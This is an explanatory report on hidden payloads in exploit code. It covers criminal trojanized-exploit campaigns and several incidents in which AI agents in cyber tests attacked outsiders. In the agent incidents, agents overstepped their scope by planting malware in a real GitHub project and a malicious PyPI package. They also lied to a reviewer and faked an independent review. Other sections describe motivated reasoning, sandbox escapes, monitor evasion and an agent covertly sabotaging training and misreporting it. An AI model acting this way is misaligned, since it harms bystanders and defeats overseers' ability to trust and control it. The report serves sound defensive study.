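Much of the attention went to a larger theft of more than 390,000 credentials, apparently for WordPress websites. MUT-1244 stole these through yawpp, a tool that checks whether WordPress passwords work, rather than from testers running exploits. Datadog Security Labs has high confidence that yawpp's users were attackers who had probably obtained the passwords illegally. The number of compromised testers is much smaller and less certain. The report's summary gives hundreds of victims, while its detailed findings give dozens, "mostly red teamers, security researchers" and others who download exploits.

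Other researchers had already exposed yawpp, its npm package and two of the repositories. Datadog found the rest largely because the attacker was careless. Every malicious change to the repositories carried the name "robert" and a ProtonMail address, so Datadog could search for both in an archive of GitHub activity, even when GitHub had deleted the repository. The malware also contained the access tokens for the accounts that stored the stolen files.

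Until then, some of the repositories had looked more trustworthy than they were because Feedly and Vulnmon, two services that track vulnerabilities, had automatically listed them as exploits for the flaws they were named after.

### Webrat's bait for beginners

Webrat is malware that its operators first spread disguised as cheats for computer games. By September 2025, they were also disguising it as exploits for recent vulnerabilities. *From cheats to exploits*, a December 2025 Securelist report by the security company Kaspersky, lists 15 repositories used to spread it.

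The malware was barely hidden. Each project had a detailed, probably machine-written description of the flaw and a link to a password-protected archive. The archive held the malicious program, a one-line script that started it, and a corrupted decoy file called payload.dll. The program gave itself administrator rights, turned off Windows Defender, the built-in antivirus software, and downloaded Webrat, which let the attackers control the machine, steal cryptocurrency wallets and Telegram, Discord and Steam accounts, log keystrokes, and record the screen, webcam and microphone.

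Kaspersky found the campaign in October but does not explain how. It believes the targets were students and inexperienced testers, because a competent professional would open such a file only on an isolated machine and would recognize Webrat, which was already well known. Kaspersky may be right about Webrat, but the next campaign fooled security professionals.

### ChocoPoC, where the exploit looked clean

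YesWeHack, a security testing company, tries to build scanners for newly published flaws before attackers exploit them. On June 25, 2026, a GitHub user suggested two exploits for a flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a website-building system, and asked the company to turn them into a scanner module. Its researchers reviewed the code, its authors and every required package before running anything. YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security company Sekoia, describes what they found.

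The exploit itself contained no malware. It required a package called frint, which had been on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, for only a month. Frint required skytext, a new package described as a tool for coloring terminal text. Skytext came only in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't read its source code. They uploaded it to VirusTotal, where no scanner flagged it, and then examined it with a reverse-engineering tool. The file contained encrypted code that led to a remote-control program, which the researchers named ChocoPoC.

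Skytext altered the tester's Python installation so that the malware would run again whenever Python started. ChocoPoC then received commands through Mapbox, a legitimate online map service, which made its traffic look ordinary. It could run any command the attacker sent. It also collected passwords, cookies and history from four browsers, along with text files, notes, databases and command histories.

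ChocoPoC defeated several checks that testers rely on. Reading the exploit carefully would have revealed only an unfamiliar package name. In a sandbox, skytext alone would also have looked clean, because the malware stayed inactive unless the exploit it came with was running. Running the whole project in a sandbox, with its packages installed, would have been more likely to expose the malware. The age of the package and of the account that posted the exploit, which was two weeks old, gave the attack away.

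The investigators then looked for other exploits that required the same packages. GitHub's search did not help, so they went through an archive of public exploits from 2025 and 2026, retrieved every list of required packages and found two more. They reached a total of seven by following accounts, email addresses and earlier research. The oldest was from November 2025. All seven targeted prominent flaws, including the React flaw that OpenAI used for its demonstrations.

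Skytext had about 2,400 downloads. Not every download means an infected machine, but downloads peaked after major flaws were published, which is consistent with testers rushing to try the exploits. One of the seven was also included in MDUT Extend, a Chinese database-testing tool, which passed the malware on to people who had never visited the attacker's page. A model that reproduced the exploit with its package list could spread the malware in the same way.

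In September 2026, SecurityLab reported on RepoGhost, a set of 52 repositories that Avyukt Security had linked to one operation. Avyukt's researchers had been looking for a working exploit for CVE-2026-41940 and found one with detailed documentation and 313 stars. The malware was at the top of the Python script, and most of the remaining code came from an unrelated AI project, apparently as padding. The malware stole browser passwords, chat and gaming sessions, and cryptocurrency wallets, but it shut down on Russian-language versions of Windows, so a sandbox running one of those versions would have recorded no theft.

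### The cases by kind of function

| Case | Exfiltration | Persistence | Callback | Broader targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-35829 | Username, hostname, contents of the home directory | Restarted with each terminal; added an SSH key | Downloaded a script from the attacker's server | None reported |
| MUT-1244 | SSH and AWS keys, command history | Backdoor | Downloaded its main program from a code-hosting site | None reported |
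| Webrat | Wallets, accounts, keystrokes, recordings | Not described | Downloaded Webrat and took the attackers' commands | None reported |
| ChocoPoC | Browser data, notes, databases, command history | Restarted with Python | Took commands through Mapbox | None reported |
| RepoGhost | Browser data, chat and gaming sessions, wallets | Not described | Downloaded further code and contacted a command server | None reported |

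In every case, the malware sent data out and contacted an outside server. A sandbox that records network traffic could catch both if the malware runs. Some of the malware also did things that fall outside the four kinds, such as mining cryptocurrency or turning off antivirus software.

The last column is empty, probably because criminals with a tester's keys can choose further targets themselves. We can therefore learn little from these cases about broader targeting, which may be what a model that oversteps its instructions is most likely to add. We can also learn little from them about the part of an exploit that runs on the target, because all five campaigns attacked whichever machine ran the downloaded code.

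### How far the comparison with models goes

When a criminal posts the same hidden malware for many victims, investigators can link the copies. Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83* describes how a search for one email address and a snippet of code led to 133 backdoored repositories, about a quarter of which posed as malware, exploits or attack tools. A script that a model writes for one tester may have no related copies, in which case antivirus companies won't have seen it and no other victim will publish a warning. A recurring cause, such as poisoned training data, could produce similar scripts for several testers, but someone would have to compare those scripts to find the pattern, and testers usually keep them confidential.

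A script from a model also doesn't come with warning signs such as a two-week-old account or a suspicious history of changes. A tester can look up the history of only the packages the script uses.

The criminals' malware also had to contact an outside address to send them what it stole, but some unrequested functions in a model's script would not need to. For example, if the hostname script also tried the flaw on the neighboring server, all of its traffic would stay inside the client's network.

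Several of the fakes exploited nothing, which a tester might eventually have noticed, but a model can write a working exploit with an extra function in it. The criminals were targeting strangers and mostly went after things that many machines have, such as browser passwords and SSH keys. A model is given the request and perhaps the scope and notes on the target, so it could tailor the extra function to that job, which would make it harder to notice.

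The survey's 1.9% isn't a usable estimate of the unknown rate of hidden payloads in model-written exploits either. It measures how often people post exploits with hidden malware on GitHub, and what causes a model to add a function is different from what motivates those people.

Being able to rule out packages, as the terms of the hostname job do, is one advantage of asking a model for an exploit. Someone who downloads an exploit has to accept the packages its author chose or rewrite it. Enforcing the hostname job's terms would have kept out ChocoPoC.

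## Incident reports: AI models that planted malicious code during cyber tests

In the summer of 2026, two organizations reported that Claude Mythos 5, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2, had planted malware in public code where strangers might run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, caught an agent offering a disguised program to an open-source project. Anthropic found that another agent had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Both agents had been told to break into a practice network and attacked outsiders as a way in.

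AI agents, not criminals, wrote the malware in these two cases, so the cases are better evidence about models than the trojanized exploits on GitHub are. But the agents deceived bystanders, and the testers who had set the task could read everything the agents did.

### The test at the AI Security Institute

AISI measures hacking skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. From July 25 to 28, 2026, it compared an existing range with a new, harder one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI let the agents use the open internet and switched off the companies' misuse classifiers to see the most the models could do.

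AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

Those rates are rough, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts. Also, most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's long campaign against two small projects.

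### A bug fix with malware in it

The campaign began when the agent mistakenly linked a developer to the exercise. The agent had read the range's DNS cache, which records the domain names that machines on a network have recently looked up. It then searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a developer whose email address used one of the cached domains, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The domain belonged to the developer's mail provider, so it didn't connect this developer to the exercise any more than it did the provider's other customers.

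The agent concluded that malware in the developer's projects, myNetwork and myPhotos, would give it control of a machine in the range. It opened a GitHub account and sent myNetwork a pull request, a proposed code change that the maintainer can accept or reject. The agent described the change in the title as a fix for a crash, but the code also contained a dropper, a small program that installs malware.

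The pull request sent to the maintainer included a dropper function that its description did not mention. This is the closest match to a hidden payload in any incident report so far, except that the maintainer had not asked for the code.

While it waited, the agent tried several other routes:

- It emailed two developers under invented names. Some of the messages carried malicious downloads meant to steal GitHub credentials, which would have let the agent approve its own change.
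- It filed a bug report on myPhotos with hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant.
- It posted a fake automated message, intended for the next AI agent to read, saying that the pull request had approval and only needed merging.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the pull request and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then replaced the payload with a new variant while claiming to have fixed a mistake. It claimed the earlier code was left over from private testing.

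Next, the agent used a second account it also controlled to join the discussion, say it had reviewed the code and report no malware. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

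Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his own reading. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer agreed and closed the pull request.

A GitHub user also ran the code from one of the malicious bug reports in an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* says the agent briefly had full control inside the container, which it explored while trying to establish persistence and watching for GitHub credentials. It recovered none, and AISI found no sign that it got any further.

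In the GitHub exchange, the agent's "fix" contained the new payload, so testers who challenge a suspicious function need to check the whole file again when they receive a corrected version. The malware's author also wrote the reassuring review, so a tester who asks a model whether the exploit it wrote contains anything extra may get an equally unreliable answer.

### How AISI noticed, and what was wrong with the test

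On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that this looked odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team started reviewing its activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also suspended its staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5.

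By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI's general system monitoring caught it, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. If the agent had stuck to its ordinary connection, it might never have triggered the alert.

AISI attributes part of what happened to its own test design. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. It had also given agents on the new range the old range's prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended task. AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

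Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The agent could not have reached the developer without that access, but the access doesn't explain why the agent invented a reviewer to defend its malware. The wrong prompt is also only a partial explanation, since AISI saw similar behavior in some runs where the agent had the right instructions.

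It is less clear what the agent thought the developer was. It once reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real" but continued to treat the people there as part of the exercise. AISI's first report did not settle the question.

In November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave AISI's fuller answer. They found evidence of what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its approach. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its arguments were often bad in ways that are easy to check:

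- The project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so the maintainer must be a planted bot. Plenty of human developers keep such a file.
- The project suited the theme of the exercise. Mythos 5 had found it by searching for words from that theme.
- A responsible designer would never make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be an actor. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

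Every argument from Mythos 5 that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. If the model had just been careless, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. In simulated reruns, Mythos 5 usually kept attacking despite added evidence that the maintainer was real, and most of the other models tested showed some of the same behavior. The researchers think the behavior came from an underlying drive to complete the task, but they had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training that might confirm this.

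This kind of reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on a model to stay within the scope of a test. A model can come up with a reason to count a neighboring server as part of the test, and a script based on that reason might describe the server as an authorized target.

### The malicious package on PyPI

OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. The case with the malicious package involved Mythos 5.

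The model's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a piece of secret information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercise. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet reachable. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

Inside the simulation, Mythos 5 found setup instructions for the fictional company's new developers. The instructions named a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. As with slopsquatting, whoever registered the name would control what people installed, although here the name came from a document instead of being invented by a model. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended this solution, but finds it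 plausible.

The model had settled on the plan within its first 70 actions, and needed more than 1,300 more to carry it out. To publish on PyPI it needed an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for free phone numbers, then for money to pay for one. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When all of that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and used an address from there to register.

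Fifteen outside systems installed the package and ran its code before PyPI's security systems removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security vendors, who routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. On one vendor's scanner, the package was able to read the scanner's own credentials and sent them to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up. The model used them to enter the vendor's live database. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

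Before publishing the package, the model wrote in its reasoning that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that it must be in a simulation, because it did not recognize the organizations that had certified the websites it was visiting and the system clock showed 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When the scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

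One other incident in Anthropic's review involved planted code. An internal research model lost contact with its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched neighboring addresses for the target and assumed the machines it found there were other contestants' targets. It broke into a real company's systems and inserted a remote-control script, but stopped when it eventually recognized the company's name.

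### Anthropic's two readings

On July 30, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and they arguably had reason to treat what they found as simulated. But it said the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing the package fell short of ideal behavior.

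By August 31, Anthropic had changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models. Anthropic's full assessment, published in September, identifies these faults as biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based on what Claude said it believed.

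The most persuasive evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding history, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion from only three results, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question in the rest. So the model could recognize the evidence, but it rarely did so while it had a plan to protect.

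Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to the malicious package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although signs that the internet was real had been accumulating. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and claimed to be certain the environment was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in 7% of cases.

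The model's conduct fits the same account. It never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. Five times, it responded to evidence that it was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though none of these steps was itself harmful. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model expressed more doubt but hardly changed its actions. It abandoned its route to PyPI only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet.

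This evidence has weaknesses. The model's answers varied with the wording of the questions, and other AI models did much of the grading. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state hinted that it had doubts it did not write down, but the company calls those results inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The September interpretation is still much better supported than the July one, which depended largely on taking the model's statements at face value.

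Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it now considers leaving certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. The tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks and one without, and it released the second because employees found it much more usable. Uncomfortably for testers, persistence also makes a model good at exploits.

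Anthropic now asks evaluators to state boundaries in test prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment. A factual claim can be false, and in this case it gave the model a reason to think the internet was fake. Testers can word the scope of a job the same way.

### METR's reviews and OpenAI's disclosures

Most of what is known about Mythos 5's behavior comes from its developer and the institute whose test went wrong. They agree on the diagnosis, but they shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

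METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is conducting an investigation under an agreement with Anthropic. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to give it confidential information. In November, AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on either case yet.

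METR has completed a review of the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment for the review but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth (METR, 2026). The review did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

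The Hugging Face attack seems to have relied mainly on stolen access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents also used credentials that other organizations had accidentally exposed. Planted material may have played a part, since in a simplified reconstruction that Anthropic built for testing, the agent uploads a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face leak an access token. If the real agents did the same, the planted material again targeted an outside company.

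By mid-September, OpenAI's public list of cases also included a notice about RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language, another about a site called DSEwiki, and nine shorter reports of misaligned behavior.

### From bystanders to the tester who asked

The planted code in these incidents can be sorted by the same four kinds of function as the criminals' malware.

| Case | Exfiltration | Persistence | Callback | Broader targeting |
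|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test | Watched for GitHub credentials and got none | Attempted in a user's container | Gave the agent brief control of that container | Two real developers and a GitHub user |
| PyPI package | Credentials from one vendor's scanner | None reported | Sent data to the model's collection point | Fifteen outside systems, then the vendor's database |
| Internal research model | Downloaded files | Not described | Remote-control script | A real company's systems |

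The last column was empty for the criminals' campaigns, but every case here involves someone outside the exercise, which is consistent with the models overreaching. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had any goal beyond the assigned one.

The incidents show that Mythos 5 can write code that does something its description leaves out, and can lie to defend that code when a reader objects. It did this without anyone asking it to deceive. The incidents leave open whether a model would ever deceive the person who requested the code.

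In both main cases, the agent had no need to hide its actions from its operators. AISI and Anthropic wanted the exercise solved, and the obstacles were a maintainer who might reject a change and a registry that required a verified email address. The agents discussed their plans freely in reasoning that their operators could read. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions.

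A tester could end up in the maintainer's position, though. Suppose the lab server in the hostname job is down, and the model predicts that the tester would reject a script that tries the next address. A model that prioritizes finishing the job over respecting the limit would have a reason to include the extra address without mentioning it. This is an inference from how these agents treated outsiders, and no incident has yet shown a model reasoning this way about its own user.

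There is slight evidence that Mythos 5 may withhold doubts from operators. When Anthropic asked it about possible harm and described its answer as a private note that operators would not read, it acknowledged the risk 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, and withholding a doubt in conversation is very different from hiding a function in a file.

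Anthropic believes that the misbehavior in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack". Authorized testers do give Claude that instruction, so this reassurance does not apply to them. In August, Anthropic said that partners with access to Mythos 5 were also using it without the usual cyber safeguards, and that it was writing guidance for them.

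The length of the work is a more encouraging difference. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the worst behavior followed long stretches of failure. A request for one short script is unlikely to involve such stretches, but an agent that spends a day trying to make an exploit work is in a situation much more like Mythos 5's.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from its internal testing and training, and found nothing else as serious. That is good evidence that attacks on outsiders were rare there, but much weaker evidence about hidden payloads, because the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. A script that quietly added a user account to a lab server might contain no such sign, so the search could have missed it.

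## Controlled experiments: when models plant code nobody asked for

The summer's incidents came from too few transcripts to estimate how often a model would do such things or what would have stopped it. Anthropic and AISI therefore rebuilt the incidents as simulations, which they could run hundreds of times while changing one detail at a time. Other researchers have tested whether a model will secretly alter work its own user requested, which is closer to planting a hidden payload.

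### Rebuilding the incidents

For the September assessment of its incidents, Anthropic put eight Claude models through simulated capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of hacking task in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. The researchers designed the exercises so that models could reach the secret data only by going outside the stated scope, onto a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models.

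These rates cover all severely harmful actions, including faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, as well as planting code. Another AI model, acting as an automated auditor, ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behavior, so a fixed exercise would probably have produced lower rates. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described the setting as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but anyone it met there as a bot or an actor.

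The results are hard to interpret because the models were right that the setting was fake. A model that attacks a simulated stranger may have judged the situation correctly, or it may have found a convenient excuse, as Mythos 5 did with real people. Testers still have reason to worry, because a practice lab is also artificial, and a model could wrongly conclude that the machine next to it is too.

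In a narrower experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI generated 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often a model tried to deliver a malicious payload to someone outside the exercise, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model started as if it had already been working on the task for a long time without success.

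| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about a third of Anthropic's runs, but they almost never tried to deliver a payload in AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action and its auditor pushed for them, so neither set of results gives a general rate of misbehavior. Mythos 5 did much worse than the other Claude models in both sets. It also did worse when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays and three other models in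 0% to 13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The two zeros in the table are not equally reassuring. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate how often it would attack real systems, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

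Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the usual production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Yet it never tried to deliver a payload in AISI's challenges. One model is weak evidence, but this suggests that a model can be very willing to do harm on request without tending to do harm nobody requested, which is the combination a tester wants.

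Models also overreached outside hacking tasks. Anthropic gave its models software and data-engineering jobs that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Anthropic suspects the main cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn its reward by cheating. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

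### How long a written limit holds

A tester can guard against overreach by telling the model what is in scope. To test how well such a limit holds, Anthropic took the transcript of the PyPI incident, added a message that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope, and restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions. The researchers varied how many turns (steps of the model's own work) came between the message and the action.

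| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it analyzed in depth. It suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it.

A tester who asks for one short script states the limit immediately before the model answers, which is close to the best case in the table. If an agent works on an exploit for hours, the limit may be hundreds of turns old by the time the agent writes the final version. Repeating the specification just before asking for the final file takes little effort and probably helps. It might be even better to open a new session with the working exploit and the specification, and ask for a version that does only what the specification says.

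The experiment doesn't show how well a limit works when it is set from the start. The prompts in the incidents had set no scope, so the reminder came after the model had already committed to an attack. An early limit might prevent the plan from forming, as Claude Code's clean record under explicit limits suggests. But even the most recent reminder failed in one replay out of ten.

The wording of limits matters too. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old hardly changed the rate (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and almost all the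 remaining actions only read pages or data. A firm note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. This supports stating limits as instructions, such as "do not contact any other machine", instead of relying on the model to infer them from who owns the neighboring server.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop in AISI's experiments. When a long run no longer fits in a model's working memory, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues edited such a summary from the incident to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every sample. When they then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

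The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the attack directly. After about four edits, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked as often as before. Most of the other models showed some gap between their answers and their actions, although its size depended on the exact question. So a model that correctly explains the scope of a job may still have written a script that exceeds it.

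The researchers point out that scope instructions usually appear in the prompt, not in a summary. But a limit that a tester adds halfway through a long job may remain only in a summary, and summaries can be misleading. The summary from the incident described real people as personas, and the researchers had to correct this before running the experiment.

Giving the model permission to fail may also help. Anthropic replayed the run in which the internal research model lost its target, adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When the replay began as the model discovered that the target was down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it began later, as the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. For the hostname job, the equivalent would be an instruction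 that the script should report the problem and stop if the lab server does not respond.

### Replaying the incidents through existing safeguards

Anthropic ran the exercises without its usual safeguards, so it later passed the three main transcripts through them to see what the safeguards would have caught.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 (PyPI package) | Opus 4.7 (company with a similar name) | Internal research model |
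|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The misuse classifiers flagged every transcript, but they would have blocked honest testing too. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens (several thousand words), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet, when it was still doing the assigned work. They respond to hacking regardless of who wanted it. Anthropic leaves them out of its cyber evaluations because they flag so much.

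Auto mode, a Claude Code feature that checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, comes closer to a misalignment monitor. Anthropic designed it to stop dangerous actions that the user may not expect. Its poor result on the internal research model may be the most relevant one for testers. Anthropic thinks the run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and auto mode's instructions allow intended exercise work. Authorized penetration tests need a similar exemption, which could also allow an unrequested attack that resembles the requested ones.

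The offline monitor reviews transcripts of the model's reasoning and actions afterwards. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor read the reasoning and treated everything as simulated and therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and reran the monitor, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But reasoning can also help a monitor. The internal research model's run would probably have gone unnoticed if its reasoning had not identified the harm.

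Someone checking an exploit could be misled in a similar way. The comments, the instructions and the model's summary all give reasons for the code, and a reviewer who reads them first may accept those reasons before noticing what the code does. It seems safer to list the script's actions before reading the model's account of them.

These replays used only transcripts that contained attacks, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate for honest exploit work. If hidden payloads are rare, that rate is the most important number.

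### Covert changes to requested work

The victims in the incidents and their reconstructions were outsiders. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would deceive the people it worked for.

In the paper's main scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the research agent of a fictional AI team. The team plans a training run that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that the model would lose its ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled it. In the run the paper describes in most detail, Gemini reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, who would restart it, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly."

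Gemini found that the training program would load any file with the right name from a certain folder without checking the contents. It put a correctly formatted file containing only zeros there, so the program ran normally but removed nothing. Gemini then reported a successful run and left out what it had done. This resembles a hidden payload in most respects, because the agent altered work its users had requested, the result looked right, and the agent's report concealed the change. The difference is that a hidden payload adds something the tester doesn't want, while Gemini disabled something the team did want.

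Twelve models each went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid one change, an unauthorized backup. The other ten hid nothing in their 200 runs, although many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 7, but both told the team.

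If exploits follow the same pattern, most unrequested additions will be described in the model's summary, and a tester who reads it carefully will find them. Finding the rest requires examining the code.

Asking a model directly sometimes reveals what it left out. Gemini admitted the zeros when the project lead asked whether the summary had omitted any local changes. In another run, it altered the training code, invented the expected measurements and directed a reviewer to a different file. The lead discovered this by comparing the files byte by byte. Asking whether a script does anything that its description omits is still useful because an admission would be very informative, though a denial would be only weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

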